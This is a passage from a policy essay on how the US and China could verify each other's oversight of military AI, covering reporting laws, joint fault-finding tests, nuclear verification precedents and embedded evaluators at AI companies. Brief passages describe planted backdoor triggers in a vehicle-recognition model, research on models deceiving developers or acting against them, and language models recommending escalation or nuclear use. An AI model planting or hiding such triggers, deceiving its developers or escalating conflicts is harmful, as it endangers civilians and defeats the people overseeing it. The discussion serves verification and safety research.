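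The bill's reporting requirements are stricter than current law. It would require a yearly report, until 2037, on how the Pentagon was administering the review. It would also allow the secretary to exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, but only if he had reviewed it, found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and told the defence committees how he meant to use it. The committees would hear about the weapon before the exemption took effect, which section 130g does not ensure for waivers. Any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days, but that power might not survive in court, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot overrule the executive without passing a law.

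The 2027 act had not become law by late July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a vote to start debating the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and that the House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) shows a new motion to take up the Senate bill on 27 July. Searches in early December found no later Senate vote and no compromise text, so it is unclear where the bill stands. There are weak signs that Congress had not finished. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only documents from the House stage, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a draft spending bill, still refers to the defence act by its Senate bill number. A December finish would not be unusual, since Congress was still working on the 2026 act in mid-December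 2025.

Until the act passes, an American certificate can cite only the 2024, 2025 and 2026 duties. A Chinese analyst should be careful about taking the close House vote as a sign of disagreement over military AI, because the House had attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to the defence act.

### What reaches a foreign government

A foreign government can read the laws that require these reports, but it usually cannot see the reports. Even an unclassified waiver notice goes only to the committees, which may choose not to release it.

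Public complaints from legislators are therefore an important source of evidence, but they are much more likely for some duties than for others. Everyone on a committee knows when a yearly report is due and can complain if it does not arrive. A waiver notice is due only after a waiver, so if the Pentagon keeps the waiver quiet, the committee has no reason to expect a notice. The yearly report partly makes up for this, because to hide a waiver completely, officials would have to withhold the notice and also leave the weapon out of a report that must include it.

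Legislators' silence is stronger evidence of compliance when they are more likely to notice a breach. Suppose the Pentagon had a 40 per cent chance of provoking a public complaint in a given year if it neglected its reports, and a 5 per cent chance if it sent them all, because politicians sometimes complain without good reason. If a foreign government was initially 50 per cent confident that the reports were arriving, a year without complaints would raise its confidence to 61 per cent. For waiver notices, the chance that anyone would notice a breach might be only 10 per cent, and a quiet year would raise confidence from 50 to just 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a duty with a fixed date provides more assurance than one that depends on an event only the ministry can see.

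Letters from individual legislators show what they have not been told. On 12 June, Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth with six sets of questions about the rewrite and asked for answers by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an adversary would trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would expel American forces, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

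The NOTUS article that said the Pentagon had not replied may have appeared before the senator's deadline, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon answered later. No law required it to, since a senator's letter is a request and the reporting duties do not cover most of what he asked. A missing answer would therefore be much weaker evidence of bad oversight than a missing yearly report.

One of his questions could produce evidence that a foreign government could check. He asked whether and how often allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it. If the Pentagon told him that it briefed Japan twice a year, the Japanese government would know whether this was true, but China would have no way to check. Japan would then have some basis for judging the Pentagon's other answers, although a ministry might well be more careful with a claim that an ally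 could contradict than with its other answers.

These exchanges usually give away little secret information. Gallego's questions reveal nothing about how any weapon works, and an adversary could think of staging a friendly-fire incident without reading them. Publishing a waiver notice would be more dangerous, because an enemy could learn from its description and rationale that a new weapon was coming and which battlefield problem it was meant to solve. The Pentagon could instead let the chairman of a committee and its leading opposition member jointly confirm that the yearly report had arrived on time and listed every waiver they knew of. That would reveal nothing about the weapons, and the opposition member would have little reason to sign a false statement.

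### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain oversees military AI more through parliamentary inquiries than through reporting laws. In January 2023, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, appointed a committee to examine AI in weapon systems. The committee took public evidence from officials, academics and industry, and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and seek a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also asked the government to give Parliament more information, and argued that ministers should not use secrecy to escape accountability.

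By convention, a British government answers such a report within about two months. The government replied in February 2024, and the Lords debated the subject in April. The government declined to adopt the definition, which is why Britain's later statement to the UN that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons is so hard to test. In November 2024, the ministry published JSP 936, its procedure for AI projects. This was a practical step in the direction the committee had wanted, but the ministry had been working on AI policy before the inquiry and might have published it anyway.

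An inquiry can cover any subject, including ones that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote reporting requirements, and it leaves a public record of the questions and answers. But it happens only once: the Lords committee ceased to exist after it reported, so it could not ask a year later what had changed. Ministers also decided how much to tell it. An American reporting duty covers fewer subjects, but it recurs, even when legislators have lost interest.

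### Are political rivals good inspectors?

Opposition politicians have advantages over foreign inspectors. They know how the ministry works, they can be approached by soldiers and engineers who are worried about a weapon, and they gain votes if they expose a scandal. In 1998, the American political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that threats of war are more credible when the opposition supports them. By the same reasoning, a certificate of oversight would be more convincing if the government's rivals had seen the evidence and endorsed the certificate.

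American legislators in 2026 have plenty of political reasons to look for faults in the military. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disputes between Congress and the Pentagon over the war in Iran and the dismissal of military leaders, so Congress is unlikely to protect the Pentagon as a favour. But politicians who want a scandal may exaggerate the faults they find. Gallego was worried about a directive that nobody outside the government had yet read, and a foreign government should be more concerned if members of the president's own party made the same complaint.

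The main objection is that both parties may want to hide the same things. Democrats wrote most of the Senate's text on autonomous weapons and the Republican majority accepted it, but their shared policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Neither party wants China to know which American weapons fail. An opposition senator who learned in a secret briefing that the munition attacked tractors in snow might decide that publicity would put soldiers at risk, and press privately for a repair. That would be responsible, but the receiving state would learn nothing about the failure or the repair.

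This objection is stronger for technical weaknesses than for breaches of procedure. An opposition senator can announce that the Pentagon is four months late with a report without telling an enemy anything about a weapon, and has a strong political reason to do so. The opposition's silence is therefore fairly good evidence that required reports are arriving, but it does little to show that the weapons they cover work.

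Some states have no opposition whose silence could count as evidence. China's National People's Congress operates under the leadership of the Communist Party, and its members cannot build careers by embarrassing the defence ministry. If China passed a law identical to section 130g, a year without complaints would be equally likely whether the ministry obeyed the law or ignored it, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. The party or the military may still conduct strict internal reviews. To convince the United States of that, China would need evidence that does not depend on domestic rivals, such as demonstrating its testing methods to American experts.

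## Joint testing on neutral models

Neither the Chinese nor the American military would want to demonstrate its testing methods on a real weapon. In a joint test, two states instead examine a neutral model, which neither military uses, and compare their results. Each side can then judge how carefully the other tests without seeing its secret systems.

### The steps of a joint test

The United States and China have not announced a procedure for such a test. To show how they would test software like the loitering munition's, they might proceed as follows.

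1. The two sides choose a small model that recognises vehicles in photographs. Its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces), so both teams can download it and confirm that their copies are identical. The model distinguishes excavators from tractors, and the excavators stand in for armoured vehicles.
2. They agree on the tasks, including the photographs, the weather conditions, what counts as a mistake, and how much time and computing power each team may use.
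3. An institute in a third country plants 20 faults. For example, it retrains the model to treat any tractor with a white cross on its roof as an excavator, and alters the control program to ignore an order to stop if two orders arrive within a second. It seals the list of faults and gives both governments a digital fingerprint of it.
4. Each team tests its copy at home, without contacting the other, and records every run.
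5. The teams exchange their reports simultaneously, so that neither can copy.
6. They open the sealed list and reconcile their differences. If one team measured an error rate of 4 per cent in snow and the other measured 9, they rerun each other's tests and change one setting at a time until the figures match.

A model from a third country would be easier to agree on than an American or Chinese one, because its faults would embarrass neither side. The institute should also leave some parts of the software intact and count false alarms, since a team that reported a fault everywhere would find all 20.

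The last step is the hardest to fake. A ministry could hire specialists to write an impressive report, but its own testers would struggle to explain an unexpected result if they had not done the testing themselves.

### Seventeen faults out of twenty

Suppose the Chinese team finds 17 of the 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 85 per cent. Because 20 faults is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is wide, from about 62 to 97 per cent. A team with a true rate of 62 per cent would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 17 or more, and a team with a true rate of 97 per cent would have about the same chance of finding 17 or fewer.

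If the team found 170 of 200 faults, the interval would narrow to between about 79 and 90 per cent. However, inventing 200 faults different enough to count as separate trials would take a lot of work.

A small test is also a poor way to rank two teams. If the American team found 12 of the 20, its interval would run from about 36 to 81 per cent, which overlaps with the Chinese team's. Two equally skilled teams would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. Newspapers would probably report a Chinese victory anyway, so the governments might agree in advance to publish only whether each team had found at least half.

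The model will also have faults that nobody planted, and the separate reports allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the Chinese team finds 12 of these, the American team finds 10, and six appear in both reports. The Americans found half of the faults on the Chinese list, so their 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults.

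The detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault the institute thought to plant. A team could find every mislabelled photograph and still miss a problem that arises only when two munitions search the same field.

### Explosions, earthquakes and a stand-in warhead

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar dispute over how to measure nuclear explosions. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it by the late 1980s, partly because American officials doubted they could verify the limit. Some suspected that Soviet tests had exceeded it. Many seismologists thought this suspicion came from misreading the geology. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal at distant stations.

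In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range. The first was in Nevada on 17 August, and the second was in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists calculate the size of the explosion from how quickly the cable shortens. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements. The two countries tried both methods, and in 1990 they signed a verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that allowed both. The treaty entered into force that December.

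Each country exploded its own bomb, so the bombs were not neutral models. But the visitors needed to measure only the yield, and the 1990 protocol let the host fit equipment that kept the cables from picking up other signals that might reveal the bomb's design. The experiment settled an argument about methods but could not show whether earlier tests had broken the limit. It would probably not have happened without the improvement in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan.

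The Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament conference set up in 1976, came closer to using a neutral model. Its seismologists, from both sides of the Cold War, wanted to know whether countries could pool their data well enough to detect secret nuclear tests. They practised mainly on earthquakes, which belong to no country. In their first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements. In the second, in 1991, countries sent fuller recordings to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, which had to reconcile their separate lists of events. The third trial, which began in 1995, used one centre instead of four. The monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty drew heavily on this work.

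The seismologists had 20 years and a steady supply of earthquakes to study. AI testers would have much less time, because a method that works on one generation of models may not work on the next. The seismologists also started long before governments were ready for a treaty, which is a good reason to start joint tests of AI early.

### A device that only answers yes or no

Britain and Norway began a project in 2007 to find out whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the hosts from an imaginary nuclear state and the British playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the material in a warhead, so the inspectors could practise with seals, cameras and radiation detectors without access to real warhead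 secrets.

The two countries also designed an *information barrier*, a measuring device that shows only a yes-or-no answer. Its detector records the pattern of gamma rays from an object, which for a real warhead would reveal details of its composition. Electronics inside a sealed box compare the pattern with an agreed criterion, then light a green or red lamp, so the inspectors see the result but never the pattern.

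The exercise showed that such inspections were practical, but it left two difficult problems. The inspectors had to trust a device that their hosts could have tampered with, and they could not take it home to examine it after it had measured a secret object. They also needed to know that the object was a warhead. If the hosts had presented a fake containing the right kind of radioactive material, the lamp would still have turned green.

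An information barrier for the munition might be a sealed computer containing the munition's software and a set of secret test photographs. A green lamp would light if fewer than 3 per cent of the simulated attacks were unintended. As with the fake-warhead problem, the inspectors would still need to know that the software in the computer was the same as the software in the depot.

Even a lamp that shows only pass or fail can reveal a lot of information. If the inspectors could change the threshold and repeat the test, each answer would halve the range of possible error rates, so seven answers would determine the rate to within 1 percentage point. If they could supply their own photographs, they could find out which camouflage patterns defeat the munition. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the threshold, the photographs and the number of runs beforehand.

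Both sides could use a neutral model to check the device itself. They could load a public model whose error rate they already knew, vary the threshold, and see whether the lamp changed colour when it should. The British and Norwegians similarly used the cobalt to find problems in the procedure before anyone tried it on a warhead.

### What the civilian institutes found

Government institutes have already tested AI models together, though none of the models was a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of an international network founded in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network was originally for "AI safety institutes" and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint exercises.

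| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Two open-weight models in the multilingual part | In the fraud and data-leakage part, two acting as agents and two as judges |
| Leading institutes | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, for the multilingual part | Singapore for fraud and data leakage, Britain for cybersecurity |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, languages | Refusal of harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents that leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks |
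| Source of differences | Testing methods | Language, type of harm, and who judged the answers | Automated judges, which people then checked |

In the first exercise, the institutes ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, detailed documentation allowed members to compare their approaches and discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Two laboratories may get different scores from the same model just because one worded a question differently, allowed a second attempt, or used a compressed copy of the model to save computing power.

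In the second exercise, the institutes tested the models with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that automated judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. Some of the remedies were simple, such as adapting translations to local culture and giving clearer instructions to the people who marked the answers. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, although China is not a member of the network.

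The third exercise concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The institutes wanted to understand the problems of testing agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) states that the results and the models' capabilities were not its main focus. In the part on fraud and data leakage, they tested in nine languages, and human reviewers could consult the automated judges' verdicts as they marked. This saves time, but a reviewer who has seen a verdict may be too ready to agree with it. In a US-Chinese test, some reviewers should mark the answers before seeing the verdicts.

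The records of runs and the methods of tracing a disagreement would carry over to a military test. The institutes have also put some of what they learned into NAAIMES (2026), the network's guide to good practice, which includes instructions for running and debugging an evaluation and tracking its results. American and Chinese testers could start from this guide instead of negotiating a procedure from scratch.

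The institutes' good relations would not carry over to joint testing between militaries. The institutes had little reason to deceive each other, and a poor score reflected on a company's model rather than on an army. They were also trying to improve their methods, not to verify each other's competence, so they did not need to plant secret faults and count how many each institute found.

Political support for even these friendly tests may be fragile. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) notes that the United States did not take part in the third exercise and that the network had not published a fourth. It also records which institutes designed each exercise and which ran the models themselves. A military test would need to record the same details, because an army that only grades answers produced on another army's computers shows very little about its own testing.

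### What American and Chinese experts agreed

American and Chinese experts have already agreed on how militaries should test AI, in a Track 2 dialogue, a meeting of academics and former officials who do not speak for their governments. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese delegations talked for nearly two years with an international delegation whose members came from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere. They completed their paper on testing in December 2024.

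A fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out 22 practices: ten on design and development, five on deployment, and seven on standards, incidents and confidence-building. Several are specific enough to guide a joint test.

- Militaries should test a system again before every move to a different operational environment, and continue testing until they retire it.
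- Testers should find out whether operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions.
- "Red teams", which attack a system to expose its weaknesses, should look for unexpected errors before deployment.
- If a system continues to learn in the field, testers should guard against the risk that it will enter a state nobody has tested.
- Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, including how much to disclose and how to protect secret information.

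The practice on transparency suggests that states publish their legal review procedures and their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be. American and Chinese teams could compare such criteria before testing anything together.

None of the 22 practices calls for a joint test. The closest is a recommendation that governments share lessons about testing and consider training programmes. The wording also leaves room for disagreement. For example, the text requires militaries to keep certain errors of generative AI "within negligible limits", but each would decide what is negligible. The paper binds neither government, and it does not show that the Chinese or American armed forces follow the practices. But experts who know both systems were able to agree on a fairly detailed description of good testing, so a lack of shared vocabulary is probably not the main obstacle.

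### Whether the governments have discussed testing

The official talks have moved more slowly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The paper recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts, and that the two sides exchange testing protocols without treating the talks as a negotiation. A joint test would be difficult to organise without technical experts on both sides who could explain why two error rates differed.

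Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held its first formal AI exchange with China in September 2026, during trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced another round for November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI and does not mention testing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, does not mention testing either. It suggests three subjects for November: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries.

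Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that testing was on the American agenda. But he was describing what he expected before the Shenzhen summit, and testing a model before release usually means testing a commercial product, not a weapon.

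It is unclear whether the exchange happened. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the November round as scheduled. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Searches by early December had found no official account of a separate November round. Public evidence shows that the United States intended to discuss testing, but not that the two governments did. There is no sign that either has proposed a joint test of military AI.

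One American proposal would bring the talks closer to military use. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, recommends that both countries test any AI that helps leaders make nuclear, military or crisis decisions. In CSIS research with the company Scale AI, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option in almost 45 per cent of cases, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. In a later study of nuclear crises, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time.

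Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were several generations old by late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but they do suggest a good task for a joint test. Each team could give a neutral model the same imaginary crisis many times, change the names of the countries, and measure whether its advice became more aggressive. CSIS points out that the governments would not have to share model weights, source code or classified data. They would have to agree on what counts as escalation, though, because a naval blockade might look restrained to the state that imposes it and like an act of war to the other.

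### Skill does not prove use

If the Chinese team finds 17 planted faults, the United States learns that China has people who can find faults, but not whether those people have ever examined a Chinese weapon. Either country could assemble its best researchers for the exercise while its arms manufacturers approved their own software. A capable AI agent might also find most of the faults for the team, which would make the result weak evidence of the testers' own skill.

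A good score is therefore weaker evidence of real oversight than it may seem, because a state with sham oversight could assemble a good team for the test. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of states with real oversight would do well, and 50 per cent of those with sham oversight. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises confidence that the oversight is real from 50 to 62 per cent, while a bad result lowers it to 29 per cent. A failure will usually be more informative than a success, since a state that cannot find faults in an excavator detector is unlikely to find them in a weapon.

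The test would be more informative if the host listed the people who regularly test its weapons and the visitors picked ten at random a week before the exercise. If 70 per cent of states with real oversight could then do well, but only 20 per cent of those with sham oversight, the ratio would rise to 3.5 and a good result would raise confidence that the oversight is real to 78 per cent. A dishonest host could still fill the list with specialists, and an honest one might refuse to provide it because the names would be useful to foreign spies.

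Another option is for each team to follow the written procedure its military uses for real weapons. The visitors could see whether the procedure finds faults, and examiners cleared to see secret files could later confirm that the munition's testers had followed it. Without that second check, a state could show foreign visitors an excellent procedure but use a much shorter one for its own weapons.

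The results do not transfer easily either. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers might reuse material from earlier tests of similar AI systems, but they describe success as a potential "significant research advance", which implies that nobody can yet rely on this approach. An error rate of 4 per cent on excavators in snow is almost no guide to the error rate on tanks under netting, even if the same engineers measured both.

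A joint test provides some assurance that published rules cannot. If a directive requires realistic trials that the state's testers do not know how to run, a joint test will probably reveal the problem, which would not be visible in the directive's text. Joint testing also gives technical experts on each side someone to call when a real system behaves strangely, although this is useful only if their governments let them answer.

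### What a rival learns from watching

Testing on a neutral model protects the host's weapons but can still expose its testing methods. Some American participants might see this as an advantage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials believe AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, and security services on both sides would presumably warn their governments of this risk.

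The faults a team misses are the most sensitive part of the results. Suppose the three faults the Chinese team missed were all hidden triggers, like the white cross on the tractor's roof. An American intelligence officer could infer that Chinese testers are poor at finding such triggers, and that one slipped into the training data of a Chinese weapon might go undetected in the weapon's trials. The Chinese team would learn about the same weakness and could correct it, but probably not in every weapon already in service.

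A state might therefore hold back its best methods or deliberately miss a few faults. This would protect its methods but make it look less competent. The other side could not tell whether the state was holding back or lacked skill, so it should treat the detection rate as a lower bound on the state's ability.

The choice of tasks can also be revealing. If China refused to include any test of cooperation between drones, American analysts might suspect that it was developing a swarm. The third-country institute could reduce this risk by proposing a broad list of tasks and letting each government strike out several without giving reasons. Each government should also strike out some harmless tasks, so that its rival could not assume every deletion concealed a weapon.

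The two sides could also limit what they exchange. For routine faults, such as mislabelled photographs, they could compare every finding and learn why one team had missed something. For hidden triggers and other faults that an enemy could plant, the institute could give each team its own results privately and tell the other side only whether that team had found at least half of the faults. The teams would lose some of the discussion that makes joint tests valuable, but neither would give its rival a list of the attacks most likely to succeed.

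## Cleared outside auditors, allied peer review and sealed records

Joint tests don't show whether a state examines its own weapons. Only someone who has seen the secret files can vouch for that, such as an outside auditor with a security clearance or an official from an allied government. The state can also seal its files with cryptography, so that anyone who checks them later can tell whether they have changed.

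### Auditors whom both sides could accept

A cleared auditor of the imaginary loitering munition would need the trust of two governments that distrust each other. The host has to trust the auditor with its secrets, so it will probably insist on one of its own citizens. The rival must then believe that this citizen would refuse to sign a false statement. To help with this, the host could list 12 people it has vetted, such as retired judges, former weapons testers and academics, and let the rival pick three. The host could not predict who would carry out the audit, and the rival would see no files.

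How much this helps depends mostly on who is on the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state with real oversight would get all three signatures 95 per cent of the time, and that the rival starts out 50 per cent confident that the oversight is real. If each candidate had an 80 per cent chance of going along with a sham, all three would sign a sham about half the time, and their signatures would raise the rival's confidence to 65 per cent. If each had a 40 per cent chance, the signatures would raise it to 94 per cent. The rival should therefore look for people who have publicly contradicted the ministry before, and a list without any would be a bad sign.

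The auditors would need the test plan, the record of each trial, the approval file, any waiver, and the version number of the software in the depots, but not the munition's software itself. Their attestation could be a short statement, for example that the army had accounted for all 310 planned trials of version 5, that the approving official received the results before signing, and that testers had rejected an earlier version. An enemy would learn almost nothing about the munition from such a statement.

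### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Two AI companies began a similar experiment in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. A defence ministry has much the same problem. Anthropic deals with it by giving outside evaluators access to the information and letting them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

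Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.

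OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations in November. One is with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which they can publish. Another evaluator, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, set out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

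| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Over 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in the preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any result about models that only OpenAI uses |
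| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, under which the company can ask evaluators to delay publication. The delay could give engineers time to fix a fault before attackers read about it.

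Apollo Research has to treat conversations with staff differently from documents. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so. Suppose an engineer told the munition's auditors that a battalion had loaded untested software, and the ministry refused to confirm it. Under the same rule, the auditors could not repeat the claim without independent proof, but they could report that the ministry had refused to confirm something they had heard, which might worry a rival more than the claim itself.

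Critics consider OpenAI's terms too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

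### What METR's first assessment showed

Only the Anthropic arrangement had produced substantial public results by early December. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

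METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

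The public wording was accurate but could mislead, and outsiders could not have discovered this. A ministry could mislead in the same way by announcing that its munition made unintended attacks in "fewer than 3 per cent" of trials when the figure was 2.97. Cleared auditors could keep the number secret and still say whether a public summary fairly reflected the secret one.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more serious point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's judgement that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator serving Anthropic's interests would have had little reason to publish this disagreement.

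But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier that year, it had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a different question, whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Companies may withhold more when the evidence would help a competitor, and armies would probably do the same when it would help an enemy.

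Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to rely on auditors' private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so outsiders need the evidence itself to debate it and improve the methods. Her objection applies to part of a military audit. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether 300 trials were enough for the munition, and an auditor's signature would not settle the matter. But any competent auditor would reach the same answer on whether the trials took place before the approval.

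### Where a military would differ

A defence ministry is very unlikely to give up its veto over what auditors publish, because the wrong sentence could get soldiers killed. It could still let auditors describe the limits of their work, as the companies do. They might write, "We asked for 45 files and received 40. Our conclusion could change if we saw the other five." Such a statement reveals no weakness, and forbidding it would itself give the rival information.

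In a military audit, even the subject of a redaction can be secret. If auditors reported that the ministry had removed a paragraph about jamming, an enemy would know to investigate jamming. The ministry and the auditors could agree on broad categories beforehand, such as "technical performance" and "operations", and publish only how many redactions fell into each.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and a ministry would want an equivalent rule for secret weapons. Its auditors could then vouch for the munition, but not for the claim that nothing is exempt. Transluce's unredacted findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Cleared legislators could similarly receive a ministry's unredacted audit, which would at least prevent officials from hiding a bad finding from everyone.

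Military secrecy also limits what auditors can learn once they are inside a ministry. An evaluator at a company may hear about an unfamiliar project over lunch, but a ministry divides its secrets into compartments and admits people only to those they need. The auditors would therefore need a complete list of compartments, or the right to ask a senior official to state in writing that their list left none out.

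An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement may be sued, whereas a cleared auditor who reveals military secrets may go to prison. The threat of prison helps protect secrets about the munition, but it could also stop an auditor from exposing a false certificate. The auditors could instead confirm in one line every three months that they still had the agreed access. If the host cut them off, they would only have to skip the next confirmation, and the rival would notice that it was missing.

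Publication delays also need a limit. A six-month delay to repair a fault in the munition would be reasonable, but an open-ended delay would let the ministry suppress the report. The auditors could immediately announce that a report existed and when they would publish it.

### Whether a rival should believe an ally

An ally's officials may already have permission to see some of the host's secrets. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a survey of such arrangements from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists American test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also have a joint testing programme. The survey also includes broader partnerships,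 such as NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence group and the AI Partnership for Defense, a Pentagon-led forum for friendly countries.

Under the test agreements, countries can pay to use each other's ranges or test together, and the Pentagon can post its staff to foreign facilities. Stanley-Lockman argues that predictable performance on an unfamiliar range shows allies that an AI system is fit for more than American tests. But she found that testing was under-represented in military AI cooperation, though that may have changed since 2021.

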